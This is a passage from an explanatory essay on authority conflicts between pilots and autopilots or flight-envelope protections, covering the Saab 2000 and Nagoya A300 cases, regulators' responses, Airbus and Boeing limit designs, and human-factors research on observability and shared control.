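| Jolt allowed in normal conditions | Minor, when the override disengages the autopilot | Minor, when the pilot later disengages it by hand |
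| Role of an alert and a procedure | May mitigate the jolt | May mitigate both the jolt and the potential hazard |

For autopilots that disengage when a pilot applies enough force to the column or wheel, the circular gives 25 pounds as a suitable threshold for some aircraft when they are not on approach. The FAA has accepted higher thresholds for some approaches, landings and go-arounds to avoid unwanted disconnections.

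The force that disengages the autopilot need not match the force that moves the elevator. A pilot might therefore push for a long time without disengaging it, so the circular warns against trim that opposes the pilot. It gave no such warning about autopilots that never disengage under force, although their trim could oppose the pilot for longer. The FAA told the AAIB in April 2018 that it had left this warning out by mistake.

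### How much time an alert gives the crew

Engineers call the alert "bark before bite". It warns the crew that the aircraft is so far out of trim that disconnecting the autopilot would cause a significant jolt or worse. The pilot can then hold the controls firmly before disconnecting it.

The Nagoya recorder data give an idea of how quickly a crew would have to respond. Suppose an alert had sounded at 11:14:25, when the stabiliser had moved 1.4°. It moved another 5.6° in the next 12 seconds, or about 0.47° a second. If the first officer had disconnected the autopilots t seconds after the alert, the stabiliser's total movement in degrees would have been

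S = 1.4 + 0.47t

At the two-to-one ratio assumed earlier, he would have needed 2S degrees of nose-down elevator to hold the original attitude, and he had 15°. If he had responded after two seconds, he would have needed 4.7°, leaving about 10° in reserve. He would have needed 8.4° after six seconds and 14° after twelve. With only 1° left at that point, the alert would have achieved almost nothing.

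The FAA assumes that a pilot takes about two seconds to respond to an autopilot disconnection during an approach, with up to one second to recognise the problem and another to react. In cruise it allows three seconds for the reaction alone. Those assumptions suit a pilot who understands what has happened. Most of the crews in these conflicts did not, and several kept pushing or pulling on the controls for much longer than twelve seconds.

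Fitting an alert also makes certification easier. A test pilot normally has hands off the controls when the autopilot disengages, and must wait before recovering. Under the 2004 proposal, the test pilot could skip this delay if the aircraft had a "bark before bite" alert, on the assumption that its pilots would already be holding the controls. That assumption is reasonable if real crews notice the alert and follow the procedure, but the test doesn't show that they will.

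The FAA also accepted alerts elsewhere in the same rule. Its draft appeared to require the autopilot itself to avoid unsafe speeds. After Dassault objected, the FAA reworded the draft to also allow an alert followed by the pilot's intervention. Accepting an alert for override was therefore part of a general approach, in which the rule sets a safety outcome and the manufacturer can rely partly on the crew to achieve it.

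### The AAIB's five recommendations

After the Saab incident, the AAIB made five recommendations to the two regulators. The ratings below are its own, as of July 2024.

| Recommendation | Addressed to | What the AAIB wanted | Response | AAIB's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016-050 | EASA | Changes to the Saab 2000's autopilot | Force disconnect judged disproportionate; a directive followed in 2018 | Partially adequate |
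| 2016-051 | EASA | A review of other airliners, with changes if needed | No other EU design needed changing; the British BAe 146 did | Adequate |
| 2016-052 | FAA | A review of other airliners, with changes if needed | Only the Saab lacked all the usual protections | Adequate |
| 2016-053 | FAA | Guidance accepting only autopilots that disengage under force and do not trim against the crew | New wording on trim | Partially adequate |
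| 2016-054 | EASA | The same change to the European guidance | New wording on trim, but an alert and a procedure may still serve as mitigation | Not adequate |

EASA went on to issue Airworthiness Directive 2018-0240 for the Saab. It later described the directive as a response to the AAIB's recommendation.

The review of other aircraft identified the BAe 146, a British four-engined regional jet. In February 2022 the UK Civil Aviation Authority issued directive G-2022-0002, which EASA adopted. The directive required operators to modify the autopilot so that it disconnected when a pilot used the electric trim switch on either control wheel. The FAA had told the AAIB in 2016 that it knew of no airliner except the Saab that lacked all the usual protections, so it may have overlooked the BAe 146.

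The BAe 146 remedy also weakens the argument from older designs, because even an autopilot with no force sensor can disconnect when the pilot uses the trim switches. This solution, already used on the Fokkers, gives a confused crew one more way to end the conflict than an alert alone.

### "Not Adequate"

The sharpest disagreement was over what regulators should approve in future. In May 2021 EASA reported that it had revised its guidance. Under the new wording, automatic trim should not oppose the crew during a sustained override "in any manner that would result in unacceptable aeroplane motion". The next sentence of the guidance allowed mitigation through "an appropriate alert and flight crew procedure".

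EASA said it had kept this option for autopilots that no force sensor could disconnect. The manufacturer would have to show that the alert was noticeable enough and sounded before the mistrim became too large, and that the crew could then recover safely by following the procedure. These conditions imply that the trim may oppose the crew to some extent, since otherwise no mistrim would build up.

The AAIB rated the reply "Not Adequate". It objected that EASA could still approve an autopilot that, like the Saab's, would not disconnect when the pilot applied force to the controls or used the trim switches, as long as the aircraft had a suitable alert and procedure. In its view, the Saab incident had shown that an alert and a procedure could not overcome a pilot's instinctive reactions. It saw no evidence or technical need for this option, which it considered less safe. The AAIB called the new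 wording "retrograde" because regulators had responded to earlier accidents and incidents by ordering changes to the autopilots themselves.

The AAIB seems right about what the wording permits, but its conclusion about alerts is too broad to draw from one flight, because a clearer warning than the Saab's might have worked. EASA's conditions would presumably rule out a warning as ineffective as the Saab's. But EASA's reply gave no figure for an acceptable mistrim and no test of whether a stressed crew would notice the alert, so much depends on how strictly it judges each design.

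SHK's objection about cost is also much weaker here. SHK was arguing against modifying aircraft already in service, whereas the AAIB wanted to change the guidance for approving new designs and major changes. Manufacturers can include a force disconnect in a new design, and many already do. The case for relying on an alert is strongest for old aircraft that would be expensive to modify.

### Change 2 to the American guidance

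The FAA's reply to the same request took longer. In September 2017 it declined to make disengagement under force the only acceptable method, but promised to extend its advice on opposing trim to autopilots that stay engaged. The AAIB at first rated this "Adequate" and closed the recommendation, then reopened it the following year. The revision, Change 2, stalled while the US Department of Transportation reviewed the FAA's guidance, and public consultation on the draft did not end until October 2023.

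The draft the FAA described in 2022 had nearly the same wording on trim as EASA's. The AAIB wanted the draft to rule out any system whose trim could oppose the crew, whatever alert or procedure came with it. On 11 June 2024 the FAA replied that it had adopted the recommendation in the final version, which it expected to publish by 30 September. The AAIB kept its rating at "Partially Adequate" until it could check the published text.

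The revised circular is now active as the FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2* (2014). The FAA lists it under the original circular's date, 27 October 2014, but Change 2 must have come out after the FAA's letter of June 2024.

It is unclear whether the FAA's circular still allows trim to oppose the crew when the aircraft has an alert. If the FAA adopted the AAIB's recommendation in full, it does not. If the FAA kept the wording it described in 2022, trim may still oppose the crew as long as the resulting motion is acceptable, and an alert may still count as mitigation.

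Even the stricter wording would not be a ban, because a manufacturer may propose a method of compliance that is not in the circular. As of June 2026, the rule itself, paragraph (l) of *Flight guidance system* in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of federal regulations), still forbids a potential hazard without specifying how to prevent it.

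## The view that automation should sometimes overrule the pilot

A force disconnect and an alert both leave the final decision to the pilot. Airbus instead designs its fly-by-wire airliners so that the pilot commands the aircraft freely up to certain limits, and the computers keep it within those limits however hard the pilot pulls. The Japanese engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki argues more broadly that a machine may need authority when a person cannot act in time.

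On a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers read the pilot's controls and send electrical commands to the actuators that move the control surfaces, so the computers can reduce a pilot's command before it reaches the tail. According to Airbus' *Flight envelope protection* (2023), this protection is meant to provide the best possible performance and control authority with the least risk of losing control or overstressing the aircraft. Airbus introduced it on its airliners with the A320 in 1988.

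### What full back stick does on an Airbus

When everything is working, an Airbus flies in "normal law", a set of control rules in which pulling the sidestick back commands a load factor, which is lift divided by weight. The load factor in level flight is 1g. Pulling fully back commands the highest load factor the computers allow, about 2.5g with the flaps retracted.

A slow aircraft would stall before reaching 2.5g, so at low speed the computers limit the angle of attack instead. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2024) for the A321neo XLR define "alpha limit" as the greatest angle of attack at which the aircraft settles with the stick held fully back. The FAA requires that no pilot manoeuvre can cause a stall while this protection works. The limit varies because, at high altitude, severe buffeting begins at a smaller angle as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound. Airbus' *Tuning Angle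 of Attack Protections at High Mach Number* (2023) explains how test pilots measure this and how engineers adjust the limit to match.

The other limits below are for the A350. They come from three FAA documents: two titled *Special Conditions* (2014), one on load factor and the other on pitch and roll, and a third on high speed.

| Quantity | Limit in normal law |
|---|---|
| Load factor, flaps and slats retracted | At least 2.5g upwards and −1g downwards must be available |
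| Load factor, flaps and slats extended | At least 2g and 0g must be available |
| Pitch | 30° nose-up, 15° nose-down |
| Bank | 67°; above 33° the pilot must hold the stick over to keep the bank |
| Speed | From 10 knots above the maximum operating speed, the computers raise the nose |

The bank and load-factor limits fit together. In a level turn at bank angle φ, the load factor is

n = 1/cos φ

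which gives 2g at 60° and about 2.5g at 66°. Those are the bank angles that the FAA says the A350's protections must normally let a pilot reach, with flaps down and up respectively.

Whether the load factor or the angle of attack stops the pilot first depends on speed. Ignoring the effects of high Mach numbers, the most an aircraft can pull before stalling is

n = (V/Vs)²

where V is its speed and Vs its stalling speed in level flight. With a stalling speed of 150 knots, an aircraft at 200 knots can pull only about 1.8g, so the angle-of-attack limit applies. The 2.5g limit takes over at about 237 knots.

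Airbus tells crews to use these limits. *Tuning Low Speed Protections* (Airbus, 2023) advises pilots escaping terrain or another aircraft to use full back stick as necessary, "without any limitation". According to Evans's *Safety in Avionics* (1999), the aircraft then pitches up to the best angle of attack, retracts its speed brakes, applies take-off thrust, and loses less height than it would if the pilot judged the pull unaided. John Lauber, then head of Airbus's safety office in Washington, told Evans that pilots rarely experience anything near 2.5g even in training. A hard limit lets them use all the permitted performance without having to judge where it ends.

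### When the limits fall away

The protections survive any single system failure, according to Airbus, but some combinations of failures remove some or all of them. According to *Normal Law Protections in the A320*, a guide by the flight-simulator project FlyByWire Simulations, certain double or triple failures put the aircraft into alternate law, which has fewer protections. The next step down, direct law, follows mainly from the loss of two or three inertial reference systems, which measure the aircraft's attitude and motion. If all electrical power fails, the pilots still have the trim wheel and rudder pedals.

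Full back stick is safe in normal law but may stall the aircraft in a law without stall protection. The FAA does not require a stall warning on the A321neo XLR while this protection works, but does require one after any protection failure that is not extremely improbable. Airbus tells crews to begin stall recovery at once if they hear the warning, because the aircraft may have reverted to an unprotected law. Crews who have learned to rely on the protection must recognise quickly when it is lost.

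These steps down help only when the computers detect the failure. A protection can also act on false data while appearing to work normally, as happened on Qantas flight 72.

### Boeing's soft limits

Boeing (2000) stated its belief that "pilots, not computers, should have final authority over an airplane". Its first fly-by-wire airliner, the 777, has protections that the pilot can override with enough force. *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001) calls this design "envelope protection" and Airbus's design "envelope limiting", although Airbus also calls its own system "envelope protection".

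If a 777 pilot banks past a set angle, a motor makes the control wheel much heavier, but the pilot can still overpower the motor and bank further. The column also becomes much heavier when the aircraft flies below a minimum speed or above its maximum operating speed, and the pilot cannot trim that force away because the computers limit the trim speed to that range. According to Bartley, who worked at Boeing, the extra force warns pilots that they are leaving the normal envelope but does not stop them. Boeing also wanted the aircraft's behavior to match pilots' earlier training and experience. It kept this approach on the 787.

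The 777 can lose its protections too, for example if all its airspeed and altitude data fail. Its pilots can also remove them with an overhead-panel switch that connects their controls to the actuators, bypassing the main flight computers. Evans reported in 1999 that Airbus had no equivalent single switch.

The sharpest disagreement is over load factor. Aircraft designers add a 50% safety margin to the 2.5g limit, so the structure should survive about 3.8g. Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot at the Air Line Pilots Association, argued that pilots should be able to use that margin when the alternative is hitting the ground. Supporters of his view could cite a Boeing 747 that survived about 5g in 1985, though it lost large parts of its tail. Lauber replied that Airbus's protections are meant to keep an aircraft out of situations that need more than 2.5g.

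Rogers proposed a button on the sidestick that would allow 3g with one press and 3.5g with two. Lauber objected that another half-g could turn an approaching stall into a real one, but that would be true only if the button also released the angle-of-attack limit. If that limit stayed, the button would have no effect in the example above until the aircraft passed 237 knots, and the aircraft would need 260 knots to reach 3g. The button would therefore be fairly harmless at low speed, but also useless. Lauber had a better objection, which was that nobody had the data to write a procedure for the button or train pilots to use it.

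The FAA acknowledged in 2014 that some pilots had become used to this extra manoeuvrability in an emergency. But its rules had never required it, and the agency saw no safety reason to reject Airbus's design. SKYbrary's *SE040*, a safety measure for new aircraft, likewise calls for protection by "hard or soft limits", with no preference between them.

Airbus reports that loss-of-control accidents have fallen by 89% on the latest generations of aircraft with envelope protection. Newer aircraft differ from older ones in many other ways, so protection may not account for the whole decline. Airbus also counts the 777 and 787 among the protected types, so the figure cannot be used to compare hard limits with soft ones.

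### Inagaki's argument from time

In *Adaptive Automation*, Inagaki (2003) rejects the rule that a human must always have final authority. He thinks authority should move between person and machine as the situation changes, and that who has it at a given time should be decided using mathematics and experiments.

Inagaki's main example is an engine failure during take-off. The pilot should stop if the aircraft is below a speed called V1, and continue otherwise. The pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide and start to close the throttles. Inagaki compared the expected losses when the alert may be false and the pilot may hesitate. He found that the pilot should decide when the aircraft is far below V1. When it is very close to V1 and the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed, the computer should decide. At speeds in between, who should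 decide depends on the circumstances.

In a simplified example, V1 is 140 knots, the aircraft gains 4 knots a second and a pilot takes two seconds to approve a stop. If the alert comes at 110 knots, the stop begins at 118 knots. If it comes at 134 knots, the stop begins at 142 knots, when the remaining runway may be too short. A computer that acted within a fifth of a second of the later alert would begin the stop at about 135 knots.

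Some pilots are faster than others, so let p be the chance that the pilot approves a necessary stop in time, and q the chance that the alert is true. L is the loss from missing a necessary stop, and C is the loss from an unnecessary one. If we generously assume that pilots reject every false alert, the expected losses are

waiting for consent: q(1 − p)L

acting automatically: (1 − q)C

Automatic action is better when the expected harm from pilots responding too late to true alerts is greater than the expected harm from the computer acting on false ones. Suppose a missed stop is twice as bad as an unnecessary one. If 99% of pilots respond in time at 110 knots, the computer should act alone only if more than 98% of its alerts are true. If only 40% respond in time at 134 knots, that threshold falls to about 45%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a fairly unreliable computer can be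 the better choice when the pilot has almost no time to respond.

When pilots see "engine failure", they have to work out whether to stop, as they should before V1, or go, as they should after it. Inagaki considered a gentler solution than overruling them, which was to display "Go" or "Abort" instead. In experiments with two colleagues, decisions were less accurate with the clearer display alone than when authority could pass to the computer.

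Airline pilots usually have more time to respond. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, notes that a collision-avoidance instruction comes 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, and that pilots should respond within five seconds. Ground proximity warnings come 20 to 30 seconds before a predicted impact. His argument therefore gives little reason to automate these escape maneuvers on airliners, although some combat aircraft have a system that pulls up if the pilot ignores the warning.

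The time between a stall warning and the stall varies with the manoeuvre. If the A321neo XLR loses its stall protection in icing, the FAA requires a speed margin of at least 3 knots or 3% between the warning and the stall. An aircraft losing one knot a second would take three seconds to lose 3 knots, but a violent pull can use up the margin much faster. The argument that pilots have too little time to react therefore supports a hard limit most strongly in abrupt manoeuvres.

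### A limit and a target

The case for letting a machine sometimes overrule the pilot does not by itself justify what the A300's autopilot did at Nagoya, because an autopilot and a protection have different kinds of goal. An autopilot holding an altitude opposes a pilot who wants to fly at any other, as in the first section's level-flight example. Inagaki describes the pilot's push at Nagoya as, for the computer, a "disturbance" to be cancelled with stronger control.

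A load-factor limit works differently. For a pull, the simplest version is

load factor commanded = the smaller of 2.5g and the pilot's demand

The load-factor limit gives pilots the g they command up to 2.5g, so a pilot who commands 4g gets 2.5g. It does not hold an altitude or flight path. It also accumulates no error while the pilot pulls, so there is nothing to undo when the pilot lets go.

Some protections start actions of their own as well as limiting the pilot's commands. High-speed protection raises the nose, and alpha floor adds thrust, even if the pilot has asked for neither. In this respect they resemble an autopilot, although their purpose is much narrower. They can still produce a bad result, as alpha floor did at Nagoya.

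### Does the pilot share the goal?

The case for a hard limit depends on the pilot wanting to avoid what the limit prevents. This is nearly always true of a stall. A pilot who pulls hard to clear a ridge wants to climb, and a stall would prevent that, so the computers help the pilot by carrying out only part of the command.

The presumption is weaker for load factor. A pilot about to hit a ridge may rationally accept structural damage to gain the last 50 feet needed to clear it. The designer, who cannot know about the ridge, has put structural safety ahead of the extra pull on every flight. The pilot would be right in this authority conflict, but it should be very rare, because the aircraft must be flying fast enough to pull more than 2.5g and the extra pull must make the difference between hitting the ridge and clearing it.

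The pilot and the computers may also agree about the goal and disagree about the facts. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, analyse this for a car whose driver starts to change lanes while a faster vehicle approaches from behind. A hard protection blocks the steering, while a soft one makes the wheel stiffer. If the computer detects the manoeuvre with probability d and recognises the danger with probability r, the chances of preventing the accident are

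hard protection: d × r

soft protection: d × r × b

where b is the chance that the driver gives up on feeling the resistance. With d = r = 0.95 and b = 0.7, the hard protection works 90% of the time and the soft one 63%. Both are equally likely to intervene by mistake when the lane is clear, but only the soft one then lets the driver carry on.

Airbus and Boeing face the same trade-off between hard limits, which protect better against pilot error, and soft limits, which let the pilot override a faulty computer. For angle of attack in normal law, a hard limit seems better as long as its sensors are working correctly, because a pilot gains so little by exceeding it and a frightened pilot may well pull through a soft one. The captain of Colgan Air 3407 pulled back against a device that was pushing the column forward. The argument for hard load-factor limits is less convincing.

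People may dislike a hard limit even when it works. Inagaki and Sheridan describe driving-simulator experiments in which the computer made no mistakes. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake, but were more reluctant to accept a system that blocked a lane change. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people mind a machine less when it does something they have neglected to do than when it stops them from doing what they want. Rogers's complaint about Airbus was of the second kind. In *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999) had also warned that people might not accept a machine with this authority, even where safety required it.

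### If the pilot is still responsible

Rogers also objected that the pilot remains ultimately responsible for the flight. Billings likewise argued that nobody can be responsible without authority. Some people outside the pilots' unions are also troubled by this mismatch. Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* reports Pritchett's concern about a legal and ethical gap between authority and responsibility in aviation rules.

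Inagaki and Sheridan answer part of the objection. They think that when a person has too little time to act, it may be unwise to hold that person responsible merely because the designer gave them all the authority. A pilot with half a second to prevent a stall has no real chance to use that authority, and so loses little if a computer takes it.

This doesn't address cases where the pilot has time to act and the computer still blocks the command. Inagaki proposes that a machine may take life-saving action without an order if the operator approved such action beforehand. Airline pilots approve Airbus's limits only in a weak sense, since they learn about them in training and cannot decline them for a particular flight. Lauber compared the limits to anti-skid brakes, which also take over part of the pilot's control and stop the aircraft better. Rogers replied that a pilot can switch anti-skid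 off.

If a pilot asks for 3g and the computers allow only 2.5g, the manufacturer that chose the limit is responsible for the missing 0.5g, as it would be if an autopilot refused a command. The regulator that approved the limit is also responsible.

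## The view that shared knowledge of intentions matters more than who wins

Force disconnects, alerts and hard limits all deal with conflicts that have already begun between a pilot and an automatic system. David Woods and Nadine Sarter, who studied how airline crews use automation, thought the more important failure comes earlier, when the pilots do not know what the automation is doing or how to redirect it. Their 1998 paper, *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, describes the resulting accidents as breakdowns in coordination. They reject both "human error" and "over-automation" as diagnoses because each blames only one part of the team formed by the pilots and the automation.

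Researchers call a crew and its automation a joint cognitive system, meaning people and machines that share the work of perceiving, deciding and acting. Billings similarly made it a principle that pilots should know what the automation is set to do and that the automation should have information about what the pilots intend.

Woods and Sarter drew on simulator studies, incident reports and conversations with pilots and instructors. They found that automation is most likely to surprise a crew when it acts without an immediately preceding command, the pilots have gaps in their understanding of it, and it gives weak feedback. All three conditions were present at Nagoya. The stabiliser moved for 19 seconds without a command from either pilot, the crew did not know how to leave go-around mode, and nothing directly alerted them to the mistrim.

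A "going sour" accident begins with a small, recoverable event, which the crew and the automation together turn into a dangerous one. The first officer's touch on the go lever fits this description. Woods and Sarter list "performed as designed" among designers' usual responses to such accidents. SHK made the same point in defence of the Saab 2000, but a system can meet its specification and still mislead its users.

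### Observability and directability

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, name two properties that designers should build in from the start. Observability means that people can see what the automation is doing and what it will do next. Directability means that they can easily redirect it when they see a need to intervene.

Woods and Sarter judge a system's observability by how much mental work it takes to get meaning from its data, not just by whether the data is displayed. They also say a good display helps people notice things they were not looking for. The captain at Nagoya read "GO AROUND" on the mode annunciator and said so aloud. To understand the danger, he also had to know that the autopilots were on, that the first officer's push would not disconnect them, and that the stabiliser was moving the other way.

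An observable autopilot would have shown, at 11:14:18, that it was about to climb while the first officer was pushing the nose down. It would then have shown how quickly the crew was running out of elevator. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, propose a suitable measure, which they call capacity for manoeuvre. For one control surface, its simplest form is

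c = 1 − |u|/u_max

where u is the surface's deflection and u_max its limit. With 15° of nose-down elevator available, the crew had 63% of it left at 11:14:25, 43% at 11:14:37 and 6% when the captain pushed the column fully forward at 11:15:03.

The middle figure is too reassuring. At the two-to-one ratio assumed earlier, holding the original attitude at 11:14:37 would have taken 14° of elevator, leaving only 7% of its travel. A useful gauge would have to show both the elevator in use and the elevator needed for balance.

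After Nagoya, the NTSB wanted an alert whenever the stabiliser moved. Woods and Sarter warn that a sound for every trim movement may give pilots too much information, since autotrim is routine. They would prefer feedback that grows stronger in stages when the automation is having difficulty, nearing the limit of its authority or competing with a pilot for a control surface. At Nagoya, competition for the elevator began as soon as the autopilots engaged, well before the stabiliser was near its limit.

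Directability would have required an easier way to change the autopilot's goal. One press of the LAND button could have resumed the landing, or at least shown the crew what else they had to select. The pilot at Moscow in 1991 wanted a shallower go-around, and a directable autopilot would have let him lower its pitch target without pushing against it with the control column.

Woods and Sarter criticise designs that offer only full automation or full manual control, because a pilot then has to take over alone while the situation is deteriorating. That criticism applies less well to Nagoya, where full manual control at 11:14:25 would probably have been enough. Their interviews help explain why crews delay taking full manual control. When asked why they had not turned a system off, some pilots said they had been trying to make it do what they had programmed.

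### What the 1996 Human Factors Team found

The FAA's Human Factors Team studied airliners from Boeing, Airbus, McDonnell Douglas and Fokker, and met with their manufacturers, several airlines and pilots' unions. Its report, *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996), made 51 recommendations. Woods and Sarter took part in the study, so the report is not independent support for their view. But the team heard concerns about mode awareness on every aircraft type it examined.

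It found several reasons why pilots lose track of modes:

- The annunciator uses short text labels, some of which appear only briefly, next to more conspicuous displays of speed, attitude and altitude.
- The automation can change mode without a pilot's command. In September 1994 this contributed to a stall near Paris-Orly, after a Tarom A310 exceeded the speed limit for its flaps.
- Some aircraft have at least five modes for descending. None of the airlines that commented on the number of modes used them all, but at least one wanted each mode.
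- On some aircraft, a mode's selector button lights up when a pilot presses it, even if the mode has not engaged.

The team rejected a suggestion to stop displaying brief transitional modes, such as altitude capture, because these modes can change how the aircraft responds to a pilot. The Moscow incident supports that decision, since the pilot's push disconnected the autopilot only after altitude capture had begun.

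Some manufacturers and airlines recommended that crews call out every mode change, while others found this burdensome and unnecessary. The team regarded call-outs as a workaround for poor design when they were the main way to keep crews aware of the mode. In *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, Sarter and Woods (2000) similarly argue that poor mode awareness is "not simply a pilot problem".

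The FAA's team also questioned designers' assumption that a crew in difficulty would turn the automation off and fly by hand, since the crew at Nagoya had turned it on. It therefore recommended reviewing all airliner autopilots for dangerous behaviour, including excessive pitch and hazardous energy states (combinations of speed, height and thrust). It wanted manuals to explain when an autopilot would engage, disengage or change mode by itself. For certification, it asked for interim guidance on pilot-autopilot interactions that cause a mistrim, followed by a revision of section 25.1329.

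Another recommendation, which came close to a specification for observability, called for better feedback when the automation acts without a direct command, blocks a pilot's command or is about to do something that matters to the crew. This remedy was less convincing than the team's diagnosis because the team found little reliable data, and no agreement, on what made feedback effective.

In its 2004 proposal for the revised autopilot rule, the FAA listed crew awareness, mode confusion and jolts caused by overriding the autopilot among the problems it was addressing, but acknowledged that one rule could not correct everything the team had found. Flight Safety Foundation (2006) reported that the FAA and the industry had started a new study to update the 1996 report and solve "persistent problems". The resulting document, the FAA's *OUFPMS Report* (2013), contained 29 findings and 18 recommendations.

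### Controls that move with the automation

Designers can make automation more observable by having it move the pilot's own controls. A computer calculates a command, and a motor moves the column or thrust lever to the position a pilot would use to give the same command by hand. The pilot can then see or feel the change without reading a display. If the pilot disagrees and holds the control still, the pilot feels the motor pushing against their hand.

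On the Airbus A320, A330 and A340, the thrust levers stay still while the autothrust changes engine power, and moving one pilot's sidestick does not move the other's. Airbus provided visual cues in place of these movements. It argued that a moving thrust lever can mislead, because its position shows only the thrust commanded. The FAA's team could not decide whether the new cues met pilots' needs.

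A moving column would not have been enough at Nagoya, because the A300's column followed only the elevator. At 11:14:37 the column was well forward, although the combined effect of the elevator and stabiliser was equivalent to nearly 6° of nose-up elevator. The Saab's column was misleading for a similar reason. To inform the pilot properly, the control would have to reflect the combined effect of the elevator and the trim.

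### Sharing one control by force

In haptic (touch-based) shared control, a person and an automatic system both apply force to the same control, and the person can overpower the system by pushing harder. Eraslan and colleagues cite experiments in which this kind of system helped drone operators avoid obstacles and drivers stay in lane.

The simplest version treats the pilot's arm and the automation's motor as springs attached to the column. The pilot is aiming for column position x_p, and the automation is commanding position x_a. Their stiffnesses, K_p and K_a, give the force each applies per degree of distance from its target. If we ignore friction and the column's own centring spring, the column settles where the forces cancel:

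K_p(x_p − x) + K_a(x_a − x) = 0

Rearranging this gives a weighted average of the two targets:

x = (1 − α)x_p + αx_a, where α = K_a/(K_p + K_a)

The automation's share of the authority, α, ranges from 0, where the pilot alone sets the column's position, to 1, where the automation alone sets it. A designer can shift authority gradually by changing K_a.

In an invented example, the pilot aims for 6° nose-down, the automation commands 4° nose-up, and the pilot's arm has a stiffness of 4 pounds per degree.

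| Automation's stiffness (pounds per degree) | Automation's share, α | Column settles at | Force the pilot feels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.25 | 3.5° nose-down | 10 pounds |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1° nose-down | 20 pounds |
| 12 | 0.75 | 1.5° nose-up | 30 pounds |

The pilot can still win in the last row by pushing harder. At a stiffness of 12 pounds per degree, holding the column at 6° nose-down takes 120 pounds, compared with about 13 pounds in the first row. By choosing the stiffness, the designer therefore also decides how easily the pilot can win.

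A pilot can feel immediately from the force that something is opposing the movement and roughly how strongly, but not what is causing it. The Fokker crew near Paris mistook the autopilot's resistance for a jammed elevator, and the Saab crew thought their controls were faulty. Haptic control would need another cue to show that the force came from the autopilot.

Averaging can also produce a bad compromise. If a pilot steers left around an obstacle while the automation steers right with equal stiffness, the aircraft flies straight toward it. The same problem arises when one is trying to land and the other to climb away.

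Haptic shared control depends on the automation having no second way to change the flight path, like the one the A300 autopilots had through the stabiliser. It would have to keep autotrim from opposing the pilot, which the AAIB also wants from conventional autopilots.

Some designs adjust the automation's authority to how firmly the person grips the control. That could reduce the effort of taking over, but a frightened pilot may grip hard without having decided to take over. Eraslan and colleagues tested arrangements in which the pilot took over from the autopilot or supervised it. They did not test haptic control, because nobody had shown that it helps after a severe failure. Participants flew more accurately after a simulated loss of control effectiveness when they were shown the remaining capacity for manoeuvre. The participants were one airline pilot and several students, and the scenario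 was a system failure rather than an authority conflict, so the results are only indirectly relevant here.

### Finding a conflict before the aircraft diverges

Designers can also look for conflicts before an aircraft flies by listing the states the crew and autopilot can be in and the actions that lead from one state to another. Tessier and Dehais define a conflict as one agent's goal blocking another's. With Sergio Pizziol, they modeled the interactions between crew and autopilot as Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens mark the current states and move when certain conditions are met. A conflict shows up as a deadlock, in which the tokens can no longer move.

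A simplified model of Nagoya needs only three variables: whether the autopilots are on, which mode is active and what the crew is trying to do. Before 11:14:18, the autopilots were off, go-around mode was active and the crew wanted to land. Engaging the autopilots from this state leads directly to a conflict. The next step is to check every action available to the crew:

| Crew action | Result in the model |
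|---|---|
| Push the column | The conflict continues and the mistrim grows |
| Press the pitch trim switch | No change |
| Press LAND alone | No change |
| Select new vertical and lateral modes | Go-around mode ends |
| Press the autopilot disconnect button | The conflict ends, but any mistrim remains |

The first officer tried the column and the trim switch, and the crew probably tried LAND, but none of these actions resolved the conflict. An analyst could have found this problem from the design alone, without knowing how often pilots would encounter it. The FAA's team similarly named the A300's mistrim as a hazard that an analysis of likely crew errors might have caught.

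A computer could also run the model in flight. It might flag a conflict when an engaged autopilot is commanding a climb and the pilot has pushed the column forward for three seconds. At Nagoya, this rule would have triggered a warning at 11:14:21, about nine seconds before the nose began to rise despite the first officer's push.

The computer would know the autopilot's target but would have to infer the pilot's. A pilot might push to land, to make the climb shallower or to help the autopilot join a radio beam. *Alert of the Second Decision-maker* (Wen, 2023) deals with the same difficulty in industrial plants. It measures how far a person and a machine differ in what they observe, how they interpret it and what they do, and treats a growing difference as a sign that the conflict is getting worse. Actions are fairly easy to compare, but interpretations are much harder because the computer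 has no direct access to what a person thinks.

### When time runs out

The main objection to this view is that better information does not determine who should prevail if a pilot and a machine still disagree. For example, before a 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, a controller told the crew of a Russian airliner to descend while the aircraft's traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS) told them to climb. They followed the controller and hit a cargo aircraft whose crew was descending on the instructions of its own TCAS. Both instructions to the Russian crew were easy to understand, but they needed a clear rule about which one to follow.

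*Aerospace Human System Integration Evolution over the Last 40 Years* (Boy, 2020) describes TCAS as having shifted authority from the ground to the aircraft, and from people to machines. Pilots and controllers had to understand the instructions and also know about this shift. Knowing who has priority is therefore part of the shared knowledge a team needs.

Woods and Sarter partly answer the question of who should win, since they want people to have the authority to direct automation. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) is more explicit, advising designers to make technology no more assertive than necessary and to have it "defer to people". So in practice this school usually sides with the pilot. Wen also thinks machines should not have priority over people, but suggests referring a conflict to a third person, which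 would rarely be possible in a cockpit.

Information can help more when pilots have more time to use it. The conflict at Nagoya lasted 31 seconds with the autopilots on, and the one near Sumburgh lasted almost three minutes. A clear explanation could have changed what either crew did. In Inagaki's rejected take-off, a pilot has only a second or two, so the designer has to decide in advance whether the pilot or the automation has authority.

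A crew may have little attention to spare even in a long conflict. Woods and Sarter point out that pilots need to communicate more with automation as the situation gets faster and harder, which is when they are least able to take on extra work. Their own argument is therefore a reason not to rely on displays alone. Shared knowledge seems more important than force for preventing conflicts, but an aircraft still needs a simple rule for ending those that occur. A force disconnect provides one, and good feedback would make the disconnect less likely to surprise the pilot.

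### Automation without a list of modes

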